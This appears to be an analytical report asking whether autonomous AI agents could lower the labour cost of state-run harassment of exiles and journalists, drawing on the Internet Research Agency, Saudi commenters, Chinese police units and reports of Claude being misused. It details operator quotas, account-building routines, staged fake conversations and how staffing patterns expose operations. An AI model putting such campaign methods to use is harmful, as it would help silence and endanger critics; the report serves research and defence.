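# Would autonomous AI agents cut the labour cost of state-run harassment campaigns?

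## What a state-run harassment campaign involves

A state-run harassment campaign is a sustained effort by a government, or people acting for it, to silence, discredit or frighten a person or small group. The targets are usually journalists, activists and opposition politicians. Operators, the people who do the daily work, post abuse and false stories from fake social media accounts, which carry the name of an invented person or of someone else. They also file false complaints with platforms, send threats and, in some countries, visit the target's relatives. All of this takes staff time. Language models can now write the posts, and AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, might take over a good deal more, depending on what the work involves.

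Much of the evidence concerns critics who have left their country. Researchers call a government's use of threats, surveillance or violence against these critics transnational repression. *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (Schenkkan, 2025) reports that Freedom House, an American research organisation, counted 1,219 direct physical incidents by 48 governments in 103 countries between 2014 and 2024. The count excludes online harassment. *The Coming Tsunami of Transnational Repression* (Deibert, 2026), testimony to a Canadian parliamentary subcommittee, distinguishes transnational repression from foreign interference because the target is a person, and the government may not much care which country that person lives in.

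### Harassment and propaganda

The same government units often run both harassment campaigns and influence operations, which are covert, coordinated efforts to shape what a public sees or believes. In *State-Sponsored Trolling*, Nyst and Monaco (2018) examined more than fifteen cases of harassment in seven countries and argued that calling these campaigns disinformation understates them. Their opening case is a campaign that began with a false story but was aimed at one person, the Ecuadorian investigative journalist Martha Roldós. In January 2014 the state newspaper El Telégrafo published her private emails with an American foundation about possible funding and portrayed her as effectively a CIA agent. Tweets and memes followed, some accusing her of a part in the alleged assassination of her parents. State radio and television repeated the story, and a week later President Rafael Correa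 congratulated the newspaper in his weekly address.

Harassment can succeed when the target is the only reader, so a small audience does not show that a campaign failed. Propaganda needs an audience, because a post meant to change how voters see a war fails if no voter reads it.

The usual measure of influence operations, the Breakout Scale, does not account for this. Ben Nimmo, then at the network analysis firm Graphika and now an investigator at OpenAI, published it in 2020. It sorts operations into six categories by how far they have spread beyond their own accounts. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* summarises the categories as follows.

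| Category | How far the operation has travelled |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

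Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that the scale lets analysts estimate impact without measuring changes in anyone's behaviour. For harassment, this can understate or overstate the impact. Two hundred abusive replies under one exile's posts belong in Category One, even if she closes her account the next day. If the campaign adds a public call to attack her, it moves to Category Six, however few people see the call. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a related criticism, that the scale suits operations that seek virality and has limits where wide exposure is unnecessary. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) goes further and treats platform metrics as intermediate variables at best, since influence consists in changed behaviour compared with what would probably have happened anyway. With harassment,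 the behaviour is easy to name, such as whether the exile stopped publishing. It is harder to tell whether the harassment caused it, because exiles stop publishing for many reasons.

Some harassment does need readers. A smear meant to cut a woman off from her diaspora community works only if people in that community see it. A few hundred of them may be enough, but a view count does not show how many viewers belong to the community.

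### The stages of a campaign

A campaign has seven stages, in roughly this order: choosing and researching the target, preparing accounts and material, the public attack, mass reporting, private threats, pressure on family or employer, and reporting results to superiors. Not every target faces all of them. The best evidence on most stages comes from targets themselves. Aljizawi, Anstis and colleagues (2024) interviewed 85 women from 24 countries of origin, all living in exile or in a diaspora and 30 of them journalists, for *No Escape*, a study from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto.

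Campaigns seem to target people when they become more visible. A Hong Kong activist told the interviewers that attacks came the day after she appeared in the media, and a Chinese activist saw a surge after she spoke in the Australian Senate. The campaign then researches the target mostly online, by monitoring social media, phishing and sometimes using spyware. Deibert describes the resulting dossiers, which may include a person's home and workplace, usual routes, religious affiliation and social relationships. Some of this work takes skill. An Iranian activist in Germany received an interview request from a supposed journalist at an American think tank, who had posted on X as a Baha'i opponent of the regime. The posts persuaded her that the person was genuine, but the meeting link carried malware. Surveillance also happens offline. Two Uyghur advocates described strangers who followed, photographed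 and filmed them when they travelled to speak at events or at the United Nations in Geneva.

Preparing accounts and material is desk work. Nyst and Monaco found cartoons and memes in nearly every case they studied. Several Azerbaijani women told Aljizawi and colleagues that their attackers had dug out old photographs and interview snippets showing contact with Armenian colleagues, and presented them as proof of treason after fighting broke out in 2020. The quality of the material varies a lot. Two Uyghur activists faced fake accounts that all used the same message templates, machine-translated from Chinese into English.

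The public attack is the visible part of a campaign, and its size is a poor guide to the number of staff behind it. During one attack, Maria Ressa, founder of the Philippine news outlet Rappler, received an average of ninety hate messages an hour. Nyst and Monaco report that in Turkey, 5,800 Twitter accounts sent 13,723 tweets against the journalist Ceyda Karan in three days, an average of fewer than three each, after two pro-government media figures with large followings took up the campaign against her. A study by Harald Waxenecker, presented in the Reuters Institute's *Anatomy of a hate campaign*, likewise found that a small number of voices led the smear campaign on X against the Guatemalan editor José Rubén Zamora and his family.

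Mass reporting means filing many false complaints so that a platform restricts or removes the target's account. It is repetitive and takes place entirely online. Women in the Citizen Lab study said complaints of hate speech or pornography got their profiles flagged or blocked, and that restoring them through the platforms' automated user services took time and effort.

Private threats work without an audience. An Iranian journalist whom the researchers call Noushin said that somebody found her son's social media profile, sent him explicit images and threatened to assault his mother in front of him.

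Campaigns most clearly move offline when they put pressure on family. Police in the home country summon relatives, or the relatives lose their jobs. Some Uyghur activists received calls from government agents who were sitting with their family members at the time. Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues (2026), in *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate*, describe threats against relatives in China as a specific feature of Chinese monitoring abroad. Schenkkan notes that states now mostly deliver such threats digitally, but the threats are frightening because someone can show up in person. Evidence of pressure on employers is thinner. Meron Estefanos, a Swedish-Eritrean activist, noticed that foreign journalists who had interviewed her seemed less willing to cover Eritrea after attackers targeted them too. She also described an assault by eight people in a nightclub, after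 a Facebook post urged Eritreans in Sweden to break her bones. Aljizawi and colleagues could not tie such assaults directly to a government. Nimmo said the operations that a Chinese police-linked user described to ChatGPT were "not just digital" (NTD, *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help*).

Outsiders seldom see the reports that operators send to their superiors. The little public evidence suggests that the number of posts matters. Members of Ireli, a pro-government youth group in Azerbaijan, sought what Nyst and Monaco call "quantitative success" because they believed that posting a lot would help them get government jobs.

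Governments also differ in how much of the work they pay for. Nyst and Monaco distinguish campaigns that a state executes itself, directs through others, incites, or endorses once they are under way. Labour cost matters mainly where the state executes or directs. When a politician denounces a critic on television and unpaid supporters carry out the harassment, the state pays almost no wages that software could reduce.

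### Effects on targets

The women in the Citizen Lab study described exhaustion, sleeplessness, anxiety and depression. Many withdrew from other exiles, since any new acquaintance might be an informer. A Syrian journalist in Britain, whom the researchers call Fatima, stopped writing about Syria when she realised that her articles brought more abuse. If she writes about it now, she publishes only in English, and she has not spoken to her parents in Syria for years. Deibert adds that complaints to the police typically achieved nothing. *Security without Safety* (Anstis, 2026), a study of exiled queer activists, concludes that mainstream cybersecurity, with its technical focus, does not address the social, reputational and psychological harm from state-sponsored attacks on a person's identity.

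Some of the women interviewed carried on despite the abuse and took it as a sign that their work was hurting the regime. Their accounts do not support the broad claim, made in a 2018 TechCentral opinion column, that rational people can resist propaganda but nobody is impervious to personal attacks on a mass scale.

All of this is self-reported. The participants believed that a state or its supporters were behind the attacks, and the researchers did not verify individual incidents. Some participants may have played down their distress, and others may have stressed the risks to emphasise the importance of their work. The selection of participants probably matters more. The researchers looked for people active as human rights defenders or journalists, and acknowledge that they may have missed some whom harassment had driven out of that work. If so, the study understates how often campaigns succeed.

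### What an agent adds to a chatbot

A chatbot answers one message at a time. An operator can ask it to translate an insult or draft a post, but then spends their time copying the text, logging in to an account, publishing it, reading the replies and going back to the chatbot with the next request.

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory that carries out a series of steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. Its tools let it open web pages, search a database, run code or post from an account. Its memory keeps a record from one day to the next, such as what a fake persona has said and to whom. It plans by dividing a goal into steps, checking how each one turned out and picking the next. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse of the company's Claude models, describes the recent change in hacking operations as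 a move "from assistant to orchestrator". In one of Anthropic's cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, two people whom the company described as undergraduates in Hunan ran "agent swarms" against roughly fifty organisations. This was hacking rather than harassment, but a similar ratio of people to targets would interest a government with many critics.

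### Three meanings of "cutting labour cost"

A government that saves labour might run the same campaigns with fewer staff, run more campaigns with the same staff, or run campaigns it previously lacked the skills for. People tend to conflate these outcomes.

Suppose a campaign takes *h* hours of operators' time and agents take over a share *s* of it, after subtracting the time people spend supervising them. Each campaign then needs (1 − *s*)*h* hours. If *s* is 0.6, a unit can keep its list of targets and dismiss 60 per cent of its operators, which saves the state money. Alternatively, it can keep all its operators and run 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as many campaigns, which endangers more critics abroad without reducing the unit's total labour cost. Finding the true value of *s* requires a task-by-task calculation, and the offline stages lower it.

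A state can also put the saved hours to both uses at once. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), which reports on Anthropic's findings, a religious affairs intelligence office in China went from "many teams of analysts" to a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. These investigations belong to the research stage, and the article doesn't give the number of analysts before or after the change.

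A count of hours leaves out scarce skills. A unit with nobody fluent in Swedish cannot run a convincing campaign in Swedish, however many people it employs. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, argue that governments once needed linguists, intelligence analysts and programmers for digital repression, and that AI can now do some of their work. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, records their caveat that all the cases come from what one company could detect over a short period. Still, software has cost less than salaried staff in this field before. The Fuller Project, which interviewed Aljizawi, contrasts the salaried agent of the twentieth century, whose job was to photograph a woman, with hacking software that a state can now buy for as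 little as $70.

### Four questions for each case

The documented operations differ in country, period and technology, so a fair comparison requires asking the same four questions about each: who did the work, what the software did, what people still had to do, and how investigators found the operation. The last question is relevant because staff leave traces. Uyghur activists noticed that abuse rose during working hours in China and usually stopped at weekends. An exile from Tanzania saw waves of comments begin early in the morning, as if the attackers "had just started their shift". Such patterns are detection signatures, meaning evidence that lets investigators link accounts or activity to one operation. A government that replaces its staff with AI agents may remove these patterns as well as saving on wages.

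The campaign against Roldós predates modern language models. State journalists, broadcasters, President Correa and his online supporters carried it out, and bots (automated accounts) amplified the messages. People had to obtain the emails, write the story and broadcast it. The newspaper and the president acted openly, but the organisation behind Correa's online supporters came to light through leaked documents from a public relations firm and an investigation that found a government contract for a troll centre.

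## Paid commenters before language models: the Internet Research Agency and others

The fullest public record of paid pro-government commenters comes from the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, which registered as a company in July 2013. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with large state catering contracts, funded it through his firm Concord, and its staff posted under invented identities in support of the Kremlin. Most of this was influence work, such as praising Vladimir Putin, disparaging Ukraine's leaders and, from 2014, stirring up political quarrels in the United States. Staff also attacked individuals, including the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. They worked with fake accounts, quotas and reports, much as a harassment unit would.

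### Staff, departments and shifts

In February 2018 a US grand jury indicted thirteen Russians and three companies over the agency's American work. Prosecutors alleged in the indictment, which BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry* reproduces, that the agency employed hundreds of people and had assigned more than eighty of them to its American department, the "translator project", by July 2016. RBC, a Russian business news outlet, got similar numbers from its own sources. It counted up to 90 people on the American desk at its peak, more than 250 in the whole agency, and about 50 still on the desk by October 2017, according to Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations* (2017).

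Other staff totals are higher. BuzzFeed's *Documents Show How Russia's Troll Army Hit America* reports more than 600, based on emails that hackers leaked in 2014. The journalist Adrian Chen cited a Russian newspaper's figure of 400 for 2015 in a New York Times Magazine article that StopFake republished. Ben Nimmo and Aric Toler estimated 800 to 900 in *How They Did It*, written for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. These totals may cover different groups, since the hacked emails also describe hundreds of freelance bloggers and Prigozhin's wider network included news sites with their own staff.

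Many of the agency's employees never wrote a comment. According to special counsel Robert Mueller's report for the U.S. Department of Justice, the agency grew from seven departments in 2013 to eighteen in 2014, including finance, human resources, graphics, analytics, search engine optimisation and two night shifts. Dozens of employees, whom the agency called "specialists", ran the American accounts.

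Lyudmila Savchuk, a journalist who took a job at the agency in January 2015 in order to expose it, described its shifts in DIIS's *My life as a troll*. The day shift ran from nine in the morning to nine at night and the night shift from nine until six, with a few hundred people always at work. Specialists on the American desk posted according to US time zones and had lists of US holidays. Working at night helped hide the kind of pattern that Uyghur activists noticed when abuse followed Chinese office hours. It did not hide the pattern completely, because Swed and Giemza point out in *Elections, AI, and Influence Campaigns* that output fell on very cold days and on holidays.

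### Quotas, instructions and the reason for hiring people

In 2013 the agency expected about 100 comments a day from each writer. Marat Burkhard, who commented on provincial message boards, told RFE/RL that his quota was 135 comments per twelve-hour shift, or about one every five minutes. Savchuk, who worked in a more skilled team, had to write five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts over two shifts. According to the hacked documents, writers on the English-language project of 2014 had a daily load of fifty comments on news articles, six Facebook accounts with at least three posts each, and ten Twitter accounts with fifty tweets. Managers enforced the targets with bonuses and fines.

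Each day began with a list of topics and the opinion to express on each one. After the murder of the opposition leader Boris Nemtsov in February 2015, managers moved Savchuk's whole team to comment sections with orders to suggest that the opposition had killed him. The reporting stage of the campaign is also documented, which is rare. Specialists recorded the views on every post and sent weekly figures to management, which presented them to Prigozhin at Concord's offices.

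Such quotas produce a lot of poor work. Savchuk recalled that employees scrolled past the articles to the comment box. One employee told an undercover reporter in 2013 that he copied text from Wikipedia because managers did not read the posts. The English project did worse, and its staff reported that American readers assumed pro-Russian comments were ideological or paid.

In an interview quoted by GIJN, Aleksey Soskovets told the reporter who applied for a job in 2013 that robots could do the work, but the agency used people because robots worked mechanically and services such as the search engine Yandex sometimes banned them. The agency did buy software, including proxy servers that hid its location and tools that scheduled posts and generated Twitter followers. It paid people to make its accounts look real. Savchuk, for example, wrote as a fortune-teller called Cantadora, whose visions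 of love and weight loss occasionally included a victory for Russia. A language model can produce this kind of variety at any hour, which removes much of Soskovets's reason for hiring people.

Some of the work took place outside the office. Two employees lied on their visa applications and spent three weeks in June 2014 travelling through nine American states to gather intelligence. The agency also spent almost $80,000 over two years on about 100 American activists, who staged some forty rallies without knowing who was paying them. An AI agent could have written the messages to the activists but could not have attended the rallies.

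The Internet Research Agency may have changed few minds. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) cite research on the agency's 2016 Twitter operation, which found that one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the cost and slow pace of human work, but note that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. The finding matters less for harassment, which can succeed even if only the target sees it.

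### Pay and budget

Savchuk earned 41,000 roubles a month in 2015, then worth $777, which Chen compared to a tenured professor's salary. Burkhard got 45,000 if he met his quota. The Moscow Times' *Former Russian Troll Describes Night Shift as 'Bacchanalia'* (2017) gives Alan Baskayev's pay on the night shift as 50,000. The American desk paid between 80,000 and 120,000, according to RBC. Good English roughly doubled the wage, so a model that writes fluent English replaces the most expensive commenters first.

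If Burkhard kept the same rota as Savchuk, two days on and two days off, he worked about fifteen shifts a month and wrote some 2,000 comments, each costing about 22 roubles (roughly 40 US cents) in wages. That excludes spending on managers, rent and equipment.

The budget figures are harder to use because they cover different things. The largest are for Project Lakhta, which included all of Prigozhin's information work, aimed at Russia, Ukraine and the European Union as well as the United States. The best evidence is FBI agent Holt's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against the project's chief accountant, Elena Khusyaynova, who kept itemised monthly budgets with entries ranging from Facebook advertisements to rubbish collection. Mother Jones' *Russian Journalists Just Published a Bombshell Investigation About a Kremlin-Linked “Troll Factory”* (2017) gives RBC's estimate for the American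 desk alone.

| Amount | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $75,000 | April 2014 | English-language project: 25 employees and expenses | BuzzFeed |
| At least 20 million roubles a month (about $400,000) | 2015 | The agency, with 400 staff | StopFake |
| Over 73 million roubles a month (over $1.25 million) | September 2016 | All of Project Lakhta | BBC |
| About 720 million roubles ($12 million) | Actual spending, 2016 | All of Project Lakhta | Holt |
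| About 733 million roubles ($12.2 million) | Actual spending, 2017 | All of Project Lakhta | Holt |
| About $2.3 million | 2016 election cycle | American work only | Mother Jones |

Meduza also reports that salaries for the entire agency came to nearly $1 million a year. That cannot be right if the agency had 250 employees, who would have cost about $2 million a year even at Savchuk's wage. The figure fits the American desk much better. Two years of salaries at that rate, plus the $200,000 a year that RBC allows for advertisements and activists, come to about the $2.3 million in the table.

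In 2015, 400 people at Savchuk's wage would have cost 16.4 million roubles a month, about four fifths of a 20 million budget. Labour's share of Project Lakhta's spending in 2016 depends on which headcount is correct. At 45,000 roubles each, 250 people would account for 19 per cent and 900 people for 68 per cent. Advertising was a minor item, with Facebook advertisements taking less than one per cent of the proposed budget in the first half of 2018.

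### The campaign against Jessikka Aro

Jessikka Aro, a reporter for the Finnish public broadcaster Yle, became the target of a hate campaign after she began investigating pro-Russian troll factories in 2014, according to the BBC's *Jessikka Aro*. In October 2018 a Helsinki court sentenced Ilja Janitskin, founder of the pro-Kremlin website MV-Lehti, to 22 months in prison on 16 charges, including defamation. It gave Johan Bäckman, a Finnish scholar living in Russia, a one-year suspended sentence. The court found that he had repeatedly contacted Aro and ridiculed her on social media for more than 16 months, according to the International Press Institute's *Finland sets precedent in sentencing journalists’ harassers*.

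An appeals court quashed Bäckman's convictions for stalking and slander, but upheld the one for inciting MV-Lehti to publish offensive stories about Aro, and cut his sentence to three months (News Now Finland, *Appeals Court cuts sentence for pro-Kremlin activist involved in online hate campaign*). Janitskin had died by then.

The campaign's link to the Internet Research Agency is weak. Aro was reporting on troll factories, and the men who attacked her supported the Kremlin, but the convictions do not show that the agency ordered the campaign, paid for it or supplied accounts. According to EUvsDisinfo, Bäckman formally represented a different Russian body until 2014, the Russian Institute for Strategic Studies, a state-funded think tank under a former head of foreign intelligence. If the state had a role at all, it was closer to what Nyst and Monaco call incitement or endorsement, and there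 was no wage bill for software to cut. A website and a few committed people kept up the pressure on Aro for well over a year.

### The Saudi commenters

The Saudi operation was a full harassment campaign, and an expensive one. In October 2018, after the killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the Saudi consulate in Istanbul, the New York Times described a group of hundreds of young men in and around Riyadh who searched Twitter for critics to silence. Its report drew on three people briefed on the project and on messages among the group's members. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, the Times reported that directors chose sensitive themes, such as the war in Yemen or women's rights, then used WhatsApp and Telegram chats to send the men daily tweet quotas and lists of people to threaten, insult and intimidate. The men also reported critical tweets as "sensitive", hoping Twitter would remove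 them. A royal adviser, Saud al-Qahtani, organised the effort.

The men earned about 10,000 riyals ($3,000) a month, according to Swarajya's *How a complicit Twitter and McKinsey helped Saudi crack down on dissent*, though Gizmodo reports only that some of them were offered that much. That is almost four times what Savchuk earned. At that rate, a hundred men would cost $3.6 million a year, and three hundred would cost nearly as much as all of Project Lakhta did in 2016.

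As in St Petersburg, the money paid for posting that was harder to detect. Twitter could detect and disable bots but had more trouble recognising people who tweeted for the government, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Saudis’ Image Makers*. Almost every task in the chats was repetitive online work, and directors had already broken it down into names and numbers. Agents could save more per person here than in the other two workforces in this section.

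The operation also extended inside Twitter. At the end of 2015, Western intelligence officials warned the company that the Saudis were grooming an employee, Ali Alzabarah, to spy on user accounts. A recruit inside the company can give a government access to private data that it cannot get by hiring more commenters or running more software.

### China's official commenters

China's government is often said to pay its online commenters 50 cents (five jiao, or about $0.08) per post, hence their nickname, the "50c party". In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) tested this claim against two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in Jiangxi province. An anonymous blogger had leaked the emails in December 2014. Commenters had sent the office copies of their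 posts to claim credit for them, and the researchers extracted 43,757 posts.

More than 200 government agencies wrote 99.3 per cent of the posts. The propaganda office itself produced about a fifth, and the rest came from bodies such as the commerce bureau, the tax bureau, the district court and township governments. King and colleagues found no evidence that commenters were paid extra, per post or otherwise. They infer that commenting was a duty of the job, or at least counted in performance reviews. They also looked for signs of bots and concluded that people had written the posts.

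The posts came in bursts, which shows how quickly an unpaid workforce can mobilise. After riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the district's office sent out an email at 5:30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it had reported to the city government hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development.

The researchers reached their national estimate of 448 million posts a year by scaling up from one district. The archive contained 30,215 posts from a single year and 202 accounts that seemed to exist only for this work. The researchers found more such accounts outside the archive, bringing the district's total to 1,031. Scaling up the posts by that ratio gives 154,216 for the district, or 0.53 per internet user. They then extended this rate to the province and the country, but used two different counts of Jiangxi's internet users, about 20 million in one step and 14.7 million in the next. Using the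 same count in both steps would give a national total of about 328 million. Both totals assume that the district is typical. The researchers also ran a survey as a check, but it tested whether they had identified the right accounts, not how many posts those accounts wrote.

About 80 per cent of the leaked posts were cheerleading for China, its martyrs or the Communist Party, and almost none argued with critics, so the content was not harassment. King and colleagues conclude that the aim was to distract the public. They say that other bodies, including the public security bureaucracy, may work differently, and the police unit that US prosecutors charged in 2023 targeted individuals.

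How the posts are staffed affects their cost more than their content does. The archive averages about ten posts a month per agency, or perhaps fifty if, as the estimate implies, it captured only a fifth of the total. Software that wrote them all would save each agency a few hours of an official's time a month, too little to dismiss anyone. Even if the rumoured fee had been real, the country's 448 million posts a year would have cost about $36 million. Agents might still appeal to such a government because they could post more, or write better, than a tax official with other things to do, but that would expand the work and hardly reduce its cost.

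### How the operations came to light

Outsiders learned about the agency mainly through its own staff and paperwork. In August 2013 a job applicant posted about her interview on the social network VK, and two reporters then applied for jobs and got inside. Hackers published the agency's emails in 2014. Early in 2015 Savchuk copied dozens of documents, secretly filmed the office and gave the material to a local newspaper. Facebook announced the removal of 470 accounts in September 2017, four years after the first articles. The next month RBC published a list of the agency's most effective accounts.

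The agency kept working after it was exposed. It changed its legal name several times, and Savchuk believed it also changed its shift times to avoid the journalists outside. She sued over her lack of a contract and won one rouble. Project Lakhta's proposed budget for June 2018, four months after the indictment, exceeded 114 million roubles, compared with about 60 million for February 2017.

The Saudi government dismissed al-Qahtani in the scandal over Khashoggi's death. In December 2019 Twitter suspended a network of accounts that it traced to Smaat, a Saudi marketing company with government links (Fortune, 2019). Some of the network's tweets had attacked Khashoggi, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analyzing a Twitter Takedown Originating in Saudi Arabia*. In November 2019 US prosecutors had charged two former Twitter employees and a Smaat executive with helping Riyadh spy on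 dissidents. Smaat may have operated separately from the young men in the group chats. In China, a state-owned newspaper responded to an early version of the King study with an editorial that the researchers interpreted as a rare admission that the commenters exist.

In all three countries, the decisive evidence came from people who did the work or from messages they sent each other. Reporters got in through job advertisements, and quotas made staff keep records of what they had posted. A unit that used agents would need far fewer recruits and could do without the group chats, so journalists would have fewer ways in, though investigators might still learn something from the accounts themselves. The remaining staff would still have to take orders, request money and report results, and emails of that kind exposed both Concord's payments and the Zhanggong commenters.

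## The Chinese police unit charged in the United States in 2023

Internal records also supplied much of what outsiders know about a Chinese police unit that, unlike the Zhanggong commenters, attacked individuals. On 17 April 2023, US federal prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed a complaint against 34 officers of the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police. *Justice Department Charges 40 Chinese Agents in Transnational Repression Scheme* (Schmitz 2023) reproduces the official announcement, which lists the counts as conspiracy to transmit interstate threats and conspiracy to commit interstate harassment. Prosecutors say the officers were current or former members of a Beijing task force called the 912 Special Project Working Group, which ran fake accounts, threatened exiles, disrupted their video meetings and posted propaganda for general audiences.

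These are allegations, and the 34 defendants are presumed innocent. They were at large when prosecutors announced the charges, probably in China. Federal courts do not open a trial without the defendant, so the evidence may never face cross-examination. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Wang Wenbin, called the case a US "manipulation of facts", according to Stars and Stripes (2023), which carried Bloomberg's account of the 89-page complaint. Three months earlier, the same prosecutors' office had lost a case against a New York City police officer whom it had accused of reporting to the Chinese consulate on Chinese citizens in the New York area. The Justice Department's *New York City Police Department Officer Charged* now opens with a notice that a court dismissed those charges. The 912 complaint does at least quote the unit's own documents.

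### Orders and shifts

The unit worked in the offices of Beijing's Municipal Public Security Bureau, which had dozens of laptops, television sets, and beds for overnight work. The FBI's affidavit describes shifts of four to ten officers around the clock, according to SC Media's *DoJ*. Staffing those shifts takes 672 to 1,680 hours a week, or 17 to 42 people working forty hours each. The 34 defendants fit that range, although some of them may have left before others joined. The unit was much smaller than the workforces of hundreds in St Petersburg or Riyadh.

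The unit's members were police officers, and 20 of the 28 whose ages prosecutors gave were in their thirties. If AI agents replaced them, the government would probably move them to other police work, so it might gain officers for that work without cutting its wage bill.

Ministry headquarters set the unit's topics. In about August 2021 it assigned the unit to argue that if "relevant parties" kept pursuing the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak, US virus laboratories should be investigated too. In May 2022 it ordered officers to use the second anniversary of George Floyd's death to publicise police brutality and racial discrimination in the United States. It also ordered articles and videos about Chinese pro-democracy activists abroad.

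Headquarters had also issued a standing order to harass one well-known critic, whom prosecutors call Victim-1. An order about an anniversary lapses within days, but a standing order has no end date, which affects staffing because officers have to keep watching the critic even when he has posted nothing.

The ministry could also bring in extra staff. China Digital Times (2023) translated screenshots of what appear to be leaked ministry instructions for a month-long operation in Beijing against "overseas cyber forces". The operation involved more than 40 police computer specialists from around the country, more than the number of people charged in the 912 complaint. The screenshots do not establish that the 912 group took part, but they suggest that the ministry valued technical skill enough to take dozens of specialists away from their usual posts for a month. Agents might make such temporary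 reinforcements unnecessary.

### Accounts, rewards and skills

Prosecutors allege that the group created thousands of fake personas on Twitter, Facebook and other sites from 2016 onwards. The personas include "Stacey Altman" of Sparks, Nevada (created in 2016), "Susan Miller" of New York (2017) and "Bill Giao" of Palo Alto (2020). If the group created at least 2,000 accounts, the 34 defendants averaged about sixty or more each over some seven years, though the group would not have used all the accounts at the same time.

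New members received a written guide to setting up and running accounts. After registering an account, an officer changed the profile picture, installed a translation tool in the browser, found articles on approved websites, translated them and posted the result. Officers checked for replies every day and answered them so the account would not seem to be flooding the site. Some joined Western religious groups or pop culture groups to make their personas look American. When certain accounts posted a message, other accounts run by the unit quickly amplified it.

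The guide left mainly translation to software. Officers did the rest by hand, and much of it was routine: registering accounts, copying articles and looking for replies. Answering a stranger in English as a plausible resident of Nevada took more skill, as did fitting in with a religious group. Recruitment was probably the hardest task. Officers picked out people who seemed sympathetic to the Chinese government and used fake personas to ask them to spread the group's material. They had to judge a stranger's politics and be discreet, since a suspicious recipient could report the approach. The Internet Research Agency had used the same method with American activists, but it also had money to pay them.

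The group tracked each officer's performance and rewarded those who ran several personas without detection by platforms or other users. Rewarding officers for avoiding detection should encourage more care than the quotas in St Petersburg did, but it can also reward accounts that nobody reads, since they are unlikely to attract complaints. One Twitter account, which prosecutors say directed antisemitic abuse at a senior executive of a US social media company, was still online when Bloomberg's reporters looked for it in April 2023. An officer could have counted it as a success even though it had no followers and almost no engagement.

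The complaint's emphasis on undetected accounts also suggests that replacing banned ones was a real burden. Officers spent time registering accounts themselves, a job that outside suppliers also do. In a later report, Graphika found that three Facebook accounts linked to Spamouflage, a Chinese network discussed below, displayed the logo of a "Salva Store" and a link to a Telegram channel. The channel belonged to a cluster that advertised Facebook accounts for sale. This suggests, but does not prove, that some operators had bought accounts instead of making them. Where accounts are already sold cheaply, an AI agent that creates them saves little labour.

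### The campaign against Victim-1

The complaint does not name Victim-1, but the description closely matches Guo Wengui, a billionaire businessman and persistent critic of the Chinese government who had moved to New York. Bloomberg's account covers the campaign against him from research to threats.

Members of the group began by monitoring Guo's social media accounts every day, including weekends and holidays. They then attacked him in public, and one member allegedly posted about him 120 times on Facebook. That is less than Marat Burkhard's quota for a single shift in St Petersburg. If 120 is typical and the posts were spread over a long period, writing them took up little of the officers' time, and most of the labour of pursuing Guo went into watching him and maintaining their accounts.

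Some of the attacks were staged as conversations. On 15 September 2021 "Marlon Pindos", supposedly a Facebook user in the Philippines, posted a video about a critic in New York, apparently Guo, with the caption "brags and cheats every day". "Lacey Sutton" replied in Chinese that he was disgusting, "Charlotte Gray" called him a liar in English, and "Julie Torres" of Madison, Wisconsin, asked why he was not in jail. Prosecutors consider all four accounts fake. A single officer or a language model could have written the whole exchange.

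The group's accounts also sent death threats and demanded that US authorities arrest Guo, according to the Justice Department's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*. US prosecutors arrested Guo and charged him with fraud in March 2023, a month before the charges against the officers became public. There is no sign that the fake accounts contributed to his arrest. The arrest makes the campaign harder to recognise from its content, since somebody who had lost money to Guo might also have called him a liar and asked why he was free. Investigators needed the order from headquarters to show that these complaints came from the police.

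### Disrupted meetings and pressure offline

The group disrupted video meetings held by other activists. At a commemoration of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, officers posted threats against participants in the chat. They flooded a meeting on countering communism and drowned it out with loud music, vulgar screams and threats. Someone had to learn when each meeting would take place and join it on time. Software can play music and post threats, so some of this work may not need people.

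A separate complaint describes a quieter way to stop a meeting. It charges Julien Jin, who worked in China as the video-call company Zoom's main contact with Chinese law enforcement, together with six police officers, two officials of China's internet regulator and another associate. (The complaint refers only to "Company-1", but CyberScoop's *US charges Chinese government officials in broad scheme to suppress dissent abroad* identifies it as Zoom.) Prosecutors allege that from 2018 Jin helped officials act against a dissident in New York City. They say he identified all the accounts connected with the dissident, had the meetings moved to a server with known delays, and later worked to block the accounts.

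According to the Justice Department's *Amended Complaint and Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrants*, the defendants targeted commemorations of the massacre in May and June 2020. They joined some meetings to look for misconduct and gathered intelligence about others beforehand. They found no misconduct, so they fabricated evidence that the meetings broke Zoom's terms of service. Jin then passed it to a senior employee in the United States, who ended at least four meetings and suspended accounts. Those shut out included paying customers in Queens and Long Island and survivors of the massacre.

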